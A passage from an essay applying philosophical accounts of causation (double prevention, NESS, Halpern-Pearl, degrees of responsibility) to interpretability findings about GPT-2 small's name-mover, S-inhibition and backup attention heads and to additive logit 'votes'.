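| STEER | N | Passes | Producer |
| STEER | S | Passes | Not a producer |

Other cases make it harder to accept that double prevention is never production. In one example from Schaffer, pulling a gun's trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the striker into the cartridge. The trigger works only by removing an obstacle, yet pulling it obviously causes the gun to fire.

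Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, proposes that double prevention is causation only if the obstacle was already at work. The trigger *interrupted* a catch that was already holding back the spring, so it counts as a cause. Billy only *blocked* the enemy pilot, who had not yet begun to stop Suzy, so he does not. Skow also argues that Hall's objections about locality and transitivity apply only to blocking. A catch has to touch the spring it holds back, whereas someone can block a merely potential obstacle from far away.

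### The S-inhibition heads

GPT-2 small has four S-inhibition heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8. They steer the name movers in layers 9 and 10 away from "John". Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how much each head changes the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. The share due to interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, as a percentage of the noising effect.

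| Head | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Share due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, head 3 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 75% |
| Layer 7, head 9 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 80% |
| Layer 8, head 6 | −0.02 | 1.21 | About 100% |
| Layer 8, head 10 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 74% |

Head 6 in layer 8 has the largest noising effect of all 144 heads, but restoring it to the altered prompt does nothing useful. The other three heads have small individual effects and act mostly by interacting with the rest of the model.

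These numbers suggest that the S-inhibition heads do not produce the answer themselves, but the low denoising scores are weak evidence for this because the altered prompts have different names throughout. Even if a restored signal steers the name movers correctly, the prompt contains no "Mary" for them to copy.

The alternative is that the S-inhibition heads produce a signal that helps to produce the name movers' attention pattern, which helps to produce "Mary". Unlike Billy's shot, the signal is a vector that the name movers read, so the causal chain has no gap. The chain also extends back to earlier heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each of the nine earlier heads that help to detect the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, noising one head made the other less important, as we would expect if the earlier heads supply the information that the S-inhibition heads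 pass on.

Skow's distinction doesn't settle the matter. A name mover computes its attention only once per position, so it was not already attending to "John" when the signal arrived. This is therefore a case of blocking, which Skow says is not causation. But his argument about distance doesn't apply, because the signal enters the same head that copies "Mary".

Looking inside a name mover doesn't fully settle it either. The head gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If "Mary" and "John" both score 2 and we ignore the other words, each gets a weight of 0.5. If the signal then lowers the score for "John" by 3, the weights become about 0.95 and 0.05, so the head writes almost twice as much "Mary". Raising the score for "Mary" by 3 would have given the same weights, because only the difference between the scores matters. So with only two words, suppressing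 "John" is the same as promoting "Mary".

Promoting "Mary" and suppressing "John" have different effects on other words. Promoting "Mary" would take attention away from "store" as well as from "John", while suppressing "John" would give "store" slightly more. Researchers could test which occurs by removing the signal from a name mover's input and measuring how attention to "store" changes. If the signal mainly suppresses "John", as Wang and colleagues' account of these heads implies, it is a double preventer at this level of detail.

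Hall discusses a similar case, in which a box fires only when it receives two inputs. Each input seems to help produce the firing, but inside the box, one input works only by stopping something that would have blocked the other. Hall argues that both descriptions can be correct, depending on the level of detail we choose. The S-inhibition heads help produce a name mover's output if we treat the name mover as a single unit that takes in a signal and a name, but they may not if we describe its individual attention scores. This seems right, but it means that researchers must choose their units before they can use intrinsicness to decide what counts as a cause.

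### Beyond a record of writes

A record of what each head contributed directly to "Mary" mostly picks out heads near the end of the model. It would leave out head 0 in layer 3, which detects repeated names. Denoising this head has no effect, but noising it lowers the logit difference by 0.54. To decide whether such a head is a producer, researchers need to know which later components used its output, how they used it, and whether anything cancelled it before it could be used.

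Hall's definition also requires researchers to compare the actual run with a simpler one, in which other components do nothing. As with ablation, they would have to choose what "nothing" means. Switching off other components changes the rescaling and the inputs to later layers, so the simpler run will rarely match the original exactly. Hall needs to allow approximate matches even for Suzy's rock, because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on it, but he doesn't specify how close a match has to be.

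Even a complete account of production would not replace dependence. Hall points out that when people decide what to do, they care about what depends on their actions. A player who wants his team to win should stay on the bench if the team is more likely to win without him, even though he can't help produce a victory from there. Similarly, an engineer who can change only one head and wants to make GPT-2 small worse at choosing "Mary" should pick head 6 in layer 8. Noising that head lowers the logit difference by 1.21 on average. The name mover with the largest denoising effect is head 9 in layer 9, and noising it lowers the difference by 0.29. But someone who wants to know where the "Mary" in the output came from should start with that name mover.

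## Whether backup heads are idle substitutes or active contributors

B in BACKUP is not a cause of Y on any of the four views, because B stays at 0 on the original prompt. Wang and colleagues called eight heads in GPT-2 small "backups" because they supposed that these heads behave like B. If they do, they are idle substitutes, but if they already promote "Mary" while the name movers are working, they are active contributors and the name is misleading. Researchers have now measured all eight, and the answer differs between heads.

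### How the eight heads got their label

After removing the three name movers, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that directly affected the output. They replaced one head's output with its value from an altered prompt and kept every other head's output unchanged. The change could then reach the logits only through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

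They kept the heads that did not already belong to another group and whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2 per cent. They call this choice arbitrary and say that the exact choice of backups made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

This rule selects heads by how much they contribute after the name movers are removed, whether or not that contribution has grown. A head that always adds the same amount to "Mary" could therefore be selected. Wang and colleagues note that the main contributors after the removal had already helped slightly before it.

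The eight heads also do different things. L9H0 means head 0 in layer 9, and GPT-2 small's last layer is layer 11.

- **L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10** behave much like name movers.
- **L10H2 and L11H9** attend equally to both names and copy both.
- **L11H2** attends more to the first "John" and mainly promotes "John".
- **L9H7** attends to the second "John". The main text of the paper describes it as copying that name, but the appendix says it writes negatively, which would make "John" less likely.

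The order of the layers rules out two of the backup heads, L9H0 and L9H7, as substitutes. The name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. A head can be affected only by heads in earlier layers, so removing the name movers does not change the output of L9H0 or L9H7. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of L9H6 and L9H9, but not of L10H0. Only the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three.

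### What each structure predicts

A third toy model, SUM, represents a head that adds its share. In SUM, A = 1, B = 1 and Y = A + B.

| Model | B's output with A present | B's output with A removed | Drop in Y from removing B, A present | Drop in Y from removing B, A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SUM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a head matters more once the name movers are removed, this rules out SUM but doesn't distinguish BACKUP from OR. Researchers have to look at what the head writes to tell those two apart. Under BACKUP, the head is preempted and writes little in favour of "Mary" until the name movers are removed, while under OR it contributes all along and writes the same either way.

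### Removing the name movers first

*Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backup heads by measuring the effect of ablating each head, first with the name movers present and then with them removed, and ranking the heads by the increase. The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. The main experiment used 96 prompts from a single sentence template and set ablated heads to zero.

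| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined, which is strong evidence that the two groups can partly replace each other.

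The second row suggests the backups are not idle, because removing them alone did as much damage as removing the name movers. But setting a head to zero also removes any constant output that later components rely on, so some of the damage may be unrelated to "Mary".

The growth score separated the eight documented backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, so a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time. The best standard method for estimating a head's importance from the undamaged model alone reached 0.665, although ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks the name movers' reached 0.93. The growth score was less accurate at the top of its ranking, where only four of the eight backups were in the first eight places and six were in the first twenty.

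The experiment included a good control for the possibility that any comparable damage would make the same heads contribute more. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and change in the model's predictions. Removing these sets instead gave an AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance. So the backups' growth depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disturbed.

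However, a high AUC does not show that the backups were idle. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effect after the same removal, so any score based on that removal has an advantage. The backups' attention to "Mary" on the undamaged run also identifies them, with an AUC of 0.96. They give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads.

To avoid this circularity, the researchers also identified weak name-moving heads without removing anything. They found five, three of them documented backups and two new (L11H1 and L11H6). When the name movers were then removed, the direct contribution of these five heads rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.05 for matched heads, so at least some weak name-moving heads respond to the removal.

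The paper also proves that measurements of each component in an undamaged model may not distinguish a "perfectly dormant" backup from an irrelevant component. In its example, the output depends on *q + (1 − q)b*, where *q* is 1 if the primary component is present and *b* is the backup's activation. But *b* is 1 even when the primary component is present, and for values of 0 and 1 the formula is equivalent to "*q* or *b*". The example is therefore a case of OR, unless we treat *(1 − q)b* as a separate variable, which makes it a case of BACKUP with *b* as R. The backup's growth in importance is the same under both descriptions.

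### What the heads write

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, which comes closer to settling the question.

| Heads | Name movers present | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

As a group, the backups were already active before the removal, and their contribution roughly tripled after it. The table also shows that the eight labelled backups provided only about half of the compensation for the loss, slightly less than the other 133 heads did.

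When the researchers reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating one backup rose gradually, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. In BACKUP, B is either off or on, whereas GPT-2 small looks more like a system in which the name movers partly turn the backups down, preempting only some of what a backup could contribute.

### Freezing the backups

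A freezing test measures how much of the repair depends on the backups changing their output. The researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at the outputs they had on the undamaged run. This is the same procedure as holding B at 0 while removing A, with the backups as witnesses. The logit difference fell by about 0.85, which is 0.57 more than the 0.28 drop when the backups were free to change.

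Freezing has no effect on a head whose output would have stayed the same, so all of the 0.57 must come from the six heads other than L9H0 and L9H7. The test also does not measure how much a head was contributing before the removal.

The researchers repeated the test with other sets of eight heads:

| Heads frozen | Further drop in the logit difference | Documented backups in the set |
|---|---|---|
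| Documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Highest growth scores | 0.90 | 4 |
| Heads whose activity best tracks the name movers' | 1.97 | 3 |
| Highest scores from a gradient method on the undamaged model | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The random result varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Even so, a set with no documented backups accounted for more than twice as much repair as the documented eight. Another selection was based on the change in direct contribution and gave a drop of 1.62. This selection repeatedly included L10H7, one of the two heads that normally make "Mary" less likely.

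### The interaction formula

Noising and denoising the same head can give very different results. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the gap the interaction effect:

INT = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) + *Y*(*a′*)

Here *a* is the original prompt, *a′* is the altered prompt and *M* is the head. The second term is the denoising run's score, and the third is the noising run's score. The noising effect is *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)), and the denoising effect is *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a′*). INT is therefore the noising effect minus the denoising effect.

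For the name mover L9H9, the denoising effect is 2.575 and INT is −2.281, so the noising effect is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. Restoring this head on the altered prompt raises the logit difference by almost 2.6, but removing it on the original prompt lowers the difference by only about 0.3, because the rest of the model makes up most of the loss.

The toy models have distinct patterns under this formula:

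| Component | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in BACKUP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B in OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B in SUM | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike growth in importance, these measurements separate an idle backup from an active redundant cause. They place L10H10, L10H6 and L10H1 among the active causes, with denoising effects of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.26, the largest of all 144 heads after the three name movers. Each must already have been writing something that favoured "Mary" over "John".

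These figures are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the individual effects vary a lot. For L10H6, the published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.65 between pairs, twice the average effect. The same head may contribute on one prompt and do nothing useful on another, so a claim about an actual cause has to specify the prompt.

### Head by head

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured how each backup's noising effect changes once the three name movers have been noised together.

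| Head | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Change in noising effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | 0.076 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H1 | 0.257 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L10H10 | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | 0.309 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | 0.126 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | 0.030 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.154 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | −0.361 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

The first four heads are the ones that behave like name movers, so they were the obvious candidates for substitutes. For three of them, the change is at most 0.02. L10H1 and L10H10 seem to be active contributors, since they matter about as much with the name movers as without them. L9H0 could not respond, and its effects are small anyway.

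L10H2 is a better example of a backup. Its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, although Wang and colleagues describe it as copying both names equally. L11H2 works against "Mary" in the undamaged model (−0.36) but helps when the name movers are gone (+0.24).

L10H7 changes even more, although nobody labelled it a backup. Its noising effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of 1.52, whereas the changes for all eight backups add up to 1.06. Much of the repair therefore seems to come from heads that were actively working against the answer and stopped. L10H7 may push down whatever name the earlier heads have promoted, so removing those heads leaves it less to push down. That could bring its effect to zero, but it doesn't explain why L10H7 becomes helpful.

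A change as small as the +0.028 for L9H7 in this table (margin of error 0.006) is not evidence that a head has taken over. L9H7's output cannot have changed, so later components must be using the same output differently.

Whether a head acts as a backup also depends on which components the experimenter noises. L10H10's effect rises by 0.050 when only L9H9 is noised, but does not rise when all three name movers are. L11H2's effect rises when all three are noised, but barely changes (+0.008) when only L9H9 is.

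### Why the two papers seem to disagree

*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the backups as a dormant branch that becomes active, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that three of the four most plausible backups hardly change. Some of this disagreement arises because the first claim is about the group and the second is about individual heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that the average noising effect of the eight heads rises from 0.06 to 0.19 when the name movers are noised, but L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four-fifths of that increase. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average effect of ablating one backup also rises, from 0.05 to 0.10.

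The papers also measure effects differently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure the logit difference between the two names. The growth score in *Conditional Co-Ablation* covers the whole vocabulary, and less than 1 per cent of each backup's measured effect lay along the difference between "Mary" and "John". A head could therefore get a high growth score mainly by affecting other words. The score also reflects only the size of an effect, not its direction. L11H2's effect on the logit difference goes from −0.36 to +0.24, a large gain for "Mary" but a decrease in size.

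The choice of ablation probably matters less for the ranking. The main experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets heads to zero, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues use values from a prompt with different names. Replacing zeros with averages, randomly sampled activations or random noise raised the AUC from 0.941 to between 0.961 and 0.974. But those tests measure how well the score recovers the eight labels, and don't show whether the effect of L10H1 or L10H10 on the logit difference would grow. The damage from removing the name movers may also depend on the ablation and the prompts. The logit difference fell by 5 per cent in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used averages and 15 templates, and by 11 per cent in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

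Whether L10H6 counts as "dormant" depends on what the word means, because the head is already active when the name movers are present and becomes more important when they are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as its example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed, but the head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.29 even on the undamaged run. In the other paper, noising the head reduces performance by 0.18 with the name movers present and by 0.27 without them.

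### Compensation by layers and by rescaling

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers, rather than single heads, and found that later layers partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups originate from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Compensation by a whole layer is harder to interpret than compensation by a head, because a layer's many parts may be doing different things. Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a newer example from GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers. The model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate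 drops.

They found a similar excess of 0.134 for layers 2 and 3, and concluded that layer 2 partly compensates for both of its neighbours. This is doubtful for layer 3, because layer 2 runs before layer 3 and so cannot respond to its absence. Either layer 3 does more when layer 2 is missing, or the two overlap like the inputs to an OR gate. The excess is the same whichever of the two layers responds, so it cannot be used to identify the backup.

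Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that part of the apparent repair comes from normalisation, the model's rescaling of the stream. If removing a head narrows the spread of values in the stream, normalisation makes every remaining contribution larger. No other head has done anything differently, so it would be wrong to say that one took over. Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally weaken a prediction and weaken it less after an ablation, which resembles what L10H7 does.

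Rescaling alone could not produce the changes in GPT-2 small. The backups' total contribution tripled, which would require the spread to fall by two-thirds. The total for the other 133 heads went from negative to positive, but rescaling divides every contribution on a prompt by the same positive number, which cannot change the sign of their total.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether rescaling explains the growth by keeping the normalisation factors at their values from the undamaged run. The documented backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983 because other heads grew less. Rescaling therefore explains some of the backups' growth, but not most of it.

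Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. Across four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, with three sentence or sequence patterns for each, growth scores agreed with the amount of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed four heads that help to continue a repeated sequence, plus ten more chosen by growth score. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. But a gradient method that used only the undamaged model chose sets that did about as much damage on average (6.9 times as much as the random sets, compared with 6.7 for growth scores). If measurements of the undamaged model can find these heads, the heads are probably not dormant.

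### The four verdicts

The comparison of views below defines the effect as "Mary" leading "John" by at least as much as it did on the original prompt. A head passes the but-for test if the lead would have been smaller without it. The comparison also treats each head's average behaviour as if it came from a single prompt.

| Kind of head | Example | But-for dependence | Other parts held fixed | NESS | Production |
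|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing contributor | L10H10 | Cause | Cause | Cause | Producer |
| Contributor that grows | L10H2 | Cause | Cause | Cause | Producer |
| Opponent that changes sides | L11H2 | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a producer |
| Contributor whose loss is overcorrected | L9H6 | Not a cause | Probably a cause | Probably a cause | Producer |
| Idle backup | B in BACKUP | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a producer |

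The views agree about standing contributors, for which "backup" is the wrong name. They also agree that L10H2 was a cause because of what it wrote on the original run. The additional support it would have given without the name movers was preempted, so that support doesn't count as a cause. A head can therefore be an active contributor even though some of its potential support goes unused.

L11H2 pushed the output away from "Mary" on the original run, and only its ability to push toward "Mary" was idle. Calling it an idle substitute therefore leaves out the effect it had, and calling it an active contributor wrongly suggests that this effect favored "Mary".

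The but-for and production views conflict over L9H6, which Wang and colleagues class as a name mover. Restoring it to the altered prompt raises the logit difference by 1.09, but noising it on the original prompt also raises the difference, by 0.47, because the rest of the model more than makes up for its absence. On the but-for view, L9H6 therefore reduced the difference, while on the production view it helped to create it by copying "Mary" to the output. Holding the later heads at their original outputs would probably make the difference depend on L9H6 again, just as freezing the backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* made it depend more on the three name movers.

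None of the eight labelled heads clearly belongs in the last row. L11H9 comes closest, with a denoising effect of 0.03 and a noising effect that rises from 0.05 to 0.11 without the name movers. An average this close to zero could mean that the head is idle on most prompts, or that it helps on some and hurts on others. Researchers would need to look at the head's output on each prompt to find out which.

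## Whether each vote in a sum causes the winning token

L10H10 adds to the logit of "Mary" whether or not the name movers are present. Much of a language model seems to behave this way, since the gates that contributed most in Chen and colleagues' circuits were sums. When dozens of components each add a little to the winning token's logit, we could say that they all caused it to win, that only the largest did, or that none did because the token would still have won if any one of them were missing.

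### The size of the logit and the choice of token

Suppose a model has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Three components add 4, 3 and 2 to the logit of "Paris" and nothing else affects it, so the logit is 9. "Rome" has the next-highest logit, 4.5. For now, assume that the three components don't affect the logit of "Rome" or one another's outputs.

Every vote is a but-for cause of the logit being 9, since removing the vote of 2, for example, would leave 7. This is why Mueller says that causes in a network are usually additive rather than redundant. But no vote is a but-for cause of "Paris" having the highest logit. Without the largest vote, 4, the logit for "Paris" would be 5, still above the 4.5 for "Rome". No vote is enough by itself, because 4 is less than 4.5.

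So no single vote was necessary or sufficient for the win, although only the votes supported "Paris". The same puzzle arises in elections. Theorists often measure a voter's power by the chance of casting the decisive vote. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) objects that voters can help to cause a result even when nobody's vote was decisive.

As with the shattered window, we can describe the effect finely ("the logit was 9") or coarsely ("Paris had the highest logit"). Lewis's idea of influence suits the finer description. With a network, we can choose between them by looking at what happens next. If the system always outputs the token with the highest logit, it adds the same word to the text whether "Paris" wins by 4.5 or by 2.5. The coarse description is then the right one for explaining that word, and the fine one for explaining how strongly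 the model favoured it. (Later tokens can still read some of the vectors computed at this position, so a vote cast before the last layer may also affect the text by another route.)

Many systems instead draw the next token at random, using the model's probabilities, so which votes pass the but-for test depends partly on chance. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only tokens, "Paris" would have a probability of 98.9 per cent. This would fall to 92.4 per cent without the vote of 2, 81.8 per cent without the vote of 3 and 62.2 per cent without the vote of 4. Suppose the system outputs "Paris" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of "Paris". To apply the but-for test to one draw, we have to keep that number the same when we remove a vote. If the number is 0.5, the system outputs "Paris" whichever single vote we remove. If it is 0.7, only the vote of 4 is a but-for cause,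 and if it is 0.95, all three are.

The model's final rescaling of the residual stream affects only the finer description. It can change the size of every logit, but it can't change which token is ahead unless the model adds a fixed bias afterwards.

### A vote that is a cause, then not, then a cause again

The NESS condition handles the choice of token better than the but-for test. A set of votes *wins* if it would put "Paris" ahead on its own, and it *blocks* if removing it would make "Paris" lose. A winning or blocking set is *minimal* if it needs every one of its members to win or block. A vote is a NESS cause if it belongs to a minimal winning set.

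| Logit of "Rome" | Minimal winning sets | Minimal blocking sets | Vote of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | {4, 3}, {4, 2}, {3, 2} | {4, 3}, {4, 2}, {3, 2} | Cause |
| 6.5 | {4, 3} | {4}, {3} | Not a cause |
| 8.5 | {4, 3, 2} | {4}, {3}, {2} | Cause |

Against a rival score of 4.5, any two of the three votes for "Paris" are enough to win, so each vote is a cause although none is necessary. Against 6.5, the votes of 4 and 3 win together. The vote of 2 can't replace either of them, because 4 + 2 and 3 + 2 both fall short, so it belongs to no minimal winning set. Against 8.5, "Paris" wins only with all three votes, so each is a but-for cause.

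More generally, a vote is a cause if some of the other votes add up to less than the rival's logit and adding this vote takes the total above it. Without the vote of 2, the possible totals are 0, 3, 4 and 7. The vote of 2 is therefore a cause if the rival's logit is below 2, between 3 and 6, or between 7 and 9, but not if it is between 2 and 3 or between 6 and 7.

Having the highest logit is a relation between "Paris" and its rivals, so a change to "Rome" can reasonably affect what caused "Paris" to win. A vote can lose and regain its status as a cause as "Rome" becomes stronger, even though the component writes the same vector each time and nothing changes between it and the logit of "Paris". Hall's principle of intrinsicness would suggest that the vote's status should stay the same. The principle does hold for the logit itself, since the component contributed 2 of the 9 in every case.

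The choice of units is a more serious problem. Suppose the component that wrote 4 consists of two neurons that each wrote 2, and we count the neurons separately, so the votes are 2, 2, 3 and 2. Against 6.5, the original vote of 2 now belongs to a minimal winning set with the 3 and either of the new 2s, so it is a cause, even though the model's computation is exactly the same. A small vote may therefore fail to count as a cause only because the researcher grouped the other votes into large blocks. When there are thousands of small votes, some combination of the others will nearly always fall just short of the rival, so nearly every supporting vote will count as a cause.

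### Why two definitions agree

In all three rows of the table, the same votes appear in the minimal winning sets and in the minimal blocking sets. A vote is a NESS cause if it belongs to a minimal winning set. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, each minimal blocking set is a cause, and the votes in it are parts of that cause. The two definitions always select the same votes in a one-step sum of supporting votes.

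If "Paris" gets votes of 4, 3 and 2 against a rival at 4.5, the vote of 2 belongs to the minimal winning set {3, 2}. Removing the 4 and the 2 blocks the win, because the 3 alone loses to the rival. Removing only the 4 doesn't block it, because the 3 and the 2 still win. Any minimal blocking set inside {4, 2} must therefore contain the 2.

The same argument works for any vote in a minimal winning set. If we remove that vote and every vote outside the set, "Paris" loses, so the removed votes form a blocking set. If we put the vote back, "Paris" wins however many of the outside votes we also restore. Any minimal blocking set among the removed votes must therefore include that vote. The reverse argument shows that any vote in a minimal blocking set also belongs to a minimal winning set.

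For a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into classes, an *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features have. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they had other values. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) shows more generally that, for any classifier, a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. The proof builds on *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), which showed that each explanation of one kind is a minimal set that shares a feature with every explanation of the other kind.

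*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation. It also distinguishes relevant features from irrelevant ones. If we treat votes as features, the vote of 2 is relevant but not necessary against 4.5, irrelevant against 6.5, and necessary against 8.5.

This result covers any classifier, so the two definitions also agree on sums with opposing votes and several rivals, as long as both consider the same alternative values for each vote. It also applies to the earlier example of the lamp with three switches, where the NESS condition and the 2015 definition both exclude the first switch. For supporting votes that are either present or absent, the 2005 definition agrees with the other two. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a definition based on NESS matches the Halpern-Pearl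 definition of that time, and every example that Halpern and Pearl had considered meets those conditions.

The agreement can fail when one component responds to another, as it did in the version of the two-guns story where the third man shoots because the second doesn't. A transformer's final sum is a single step, but by then the components in later layers have already responded to what earlier ones wrote. The result therefore applies to the votes in the actual run, but not to what would happen if we ablated a head and let later heads respond.

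### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose grading causes by their degree of responsibility. A cause's degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. A candidate that is not a cause gets 0.

If a politician wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter's choice became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1. If two rocks hit a bottle at the same time, each throw has a degree of 1/2.

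The measure is less suitable for votes of unequal size. If votes of 4, 3 and 2 for "Paris" face a rival at 4.5, removing one other vote is enough to make any of them decisive, so all three get 1/2. For a network, it may be better to measure how much support for "Paris" would have to disappear before a given vote became decisive. "Paris" leads by 4.5 in this example, so a vote of 4 becomes decisive after a loss of just over 0.5, and a vote of 2 after a loss of just over 2.5.

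| Logit of "Rome" | Responsibility of the votes of 4, 3 and 2 | Loss of support before each becomes decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 |
| 6.5 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 8.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

By this measure, the vote of 2 comes steadily closer to being decisive as "Rome" gets stronger, including at 6.5. Researchers can test this by turning a component down instead of removing it, as in the experiment that reduced GPT-2 small's name movers in steps of a quarter. If we allow partial reductions, the 2005 definition counts the vote of 2 as a cause when "Rome" has 6.5 too, because if we lower the vote of 4 to 3.4, "Paris" wins with the vote of 2 and loses without it. The 2015 definition still excludes the vote of 2, because changing the vote of 4 alone makes "Paris" lose.

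Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the credit. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they don't behave like probabilities. In the voting examples, the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and the six voters' degrees add up to 6.

Other writers have also treated causation as a matter of degree. For work on partial causation, *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* refers to Wright, Hall, and Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, among others. One simple way to obtain shares from the NESS condition is to count the winning sets that need each vote. Against a rival at 5.5, the winning sets are {4, 3}, {4, 2} and {4, 3, 2}. All three need the vote of 4, while only one needs the 3 and only one needs the 2, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The votes of 3 and 2 get equal shares because they play the same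 role in the result, despite their different sizes. If the effect is the logit itself, no such scheme is necessary, because each vote's size is already its share. (Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over every order of adding the components, give the same answer in that case.)

The results also depend on what replaces a vote. Chockler and Halpern's voters switch to the other candidate. If they could only abstain, ten of the eleven would have to do so before the last one became decisive, and each voter's degree of responsibility would be 1/11. Setting a component's output to zero resembles abstaining. Replacing it with the component's output on a prompt about the Colosseum may instead switch the vote from "Paris" to "Rome".

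Suppose each vote switches in this way, and "Rome" starts at 4.5. Switching the vote of 3 gives "Rome" a lead of 7.5 to 6, and switching the vote of 4 gives it a larger lead. Switching the vote of 2 leaves "Paris" ahead by 7 to 6.5. The votes of 4 and 3 are now but-for causes, each with degree 1, and the vote of 2 is not part of any cause, so its degree is 0. All three had degree 1/2 before, although the original run was the same.

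The changes we allow also matter for preemption. In the staggered story, Suzy's throw has a degree of 1 if we may imagine that she doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses. If we rule that out because his aim is perfect, we have to stop Billy from throwing, and her degree falls to 1/2. A's degree in BACKUP likewise depends on whether we may hold B at 0.

Averaging responsibility over many prompts also hides how it varies between them. A head that is decisive on a tenth of prompts and irrelevant on the rest has the same average as a head that shares the work with nine others on every prompt. Chockler and Halpern make a similar distinction between responsibility and blame, which is the degree of responsibility someone can expect to have given what they know. In their example of a firing squad of ten, one marksman has live bullets but nobody knows which. Only that marksman is responsible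 for the death, with a degree of 1, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Votes against

Some components reduce the winning token's logit, as GPT-2 small's negative name movers do to "Mary", and these opposing votes can determine which other votes count as causes. Suppose a fourth component subtracts 2 from "Paris", which now leads "Rome" by 7 to 4.5. For the supporting votes, this is the same as raising "Rome" to 6.5, so the vote of 2 is no longer a cause of the win. If the fourth component subtracts 4 instead, the result is the same as raising "Rome" to 8.5, and all three supporting votes become but-for causes.

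Chockler and Halpern give voters for the losing candidate a responsibility of 0. A component that opposes "Paris" also has a responsibility of 0 if the alternative is its absence, because removing it could only help "Paris". The component is still a cause of the logit being 7 rather than 9, so we should say that "Paris" won despite it.

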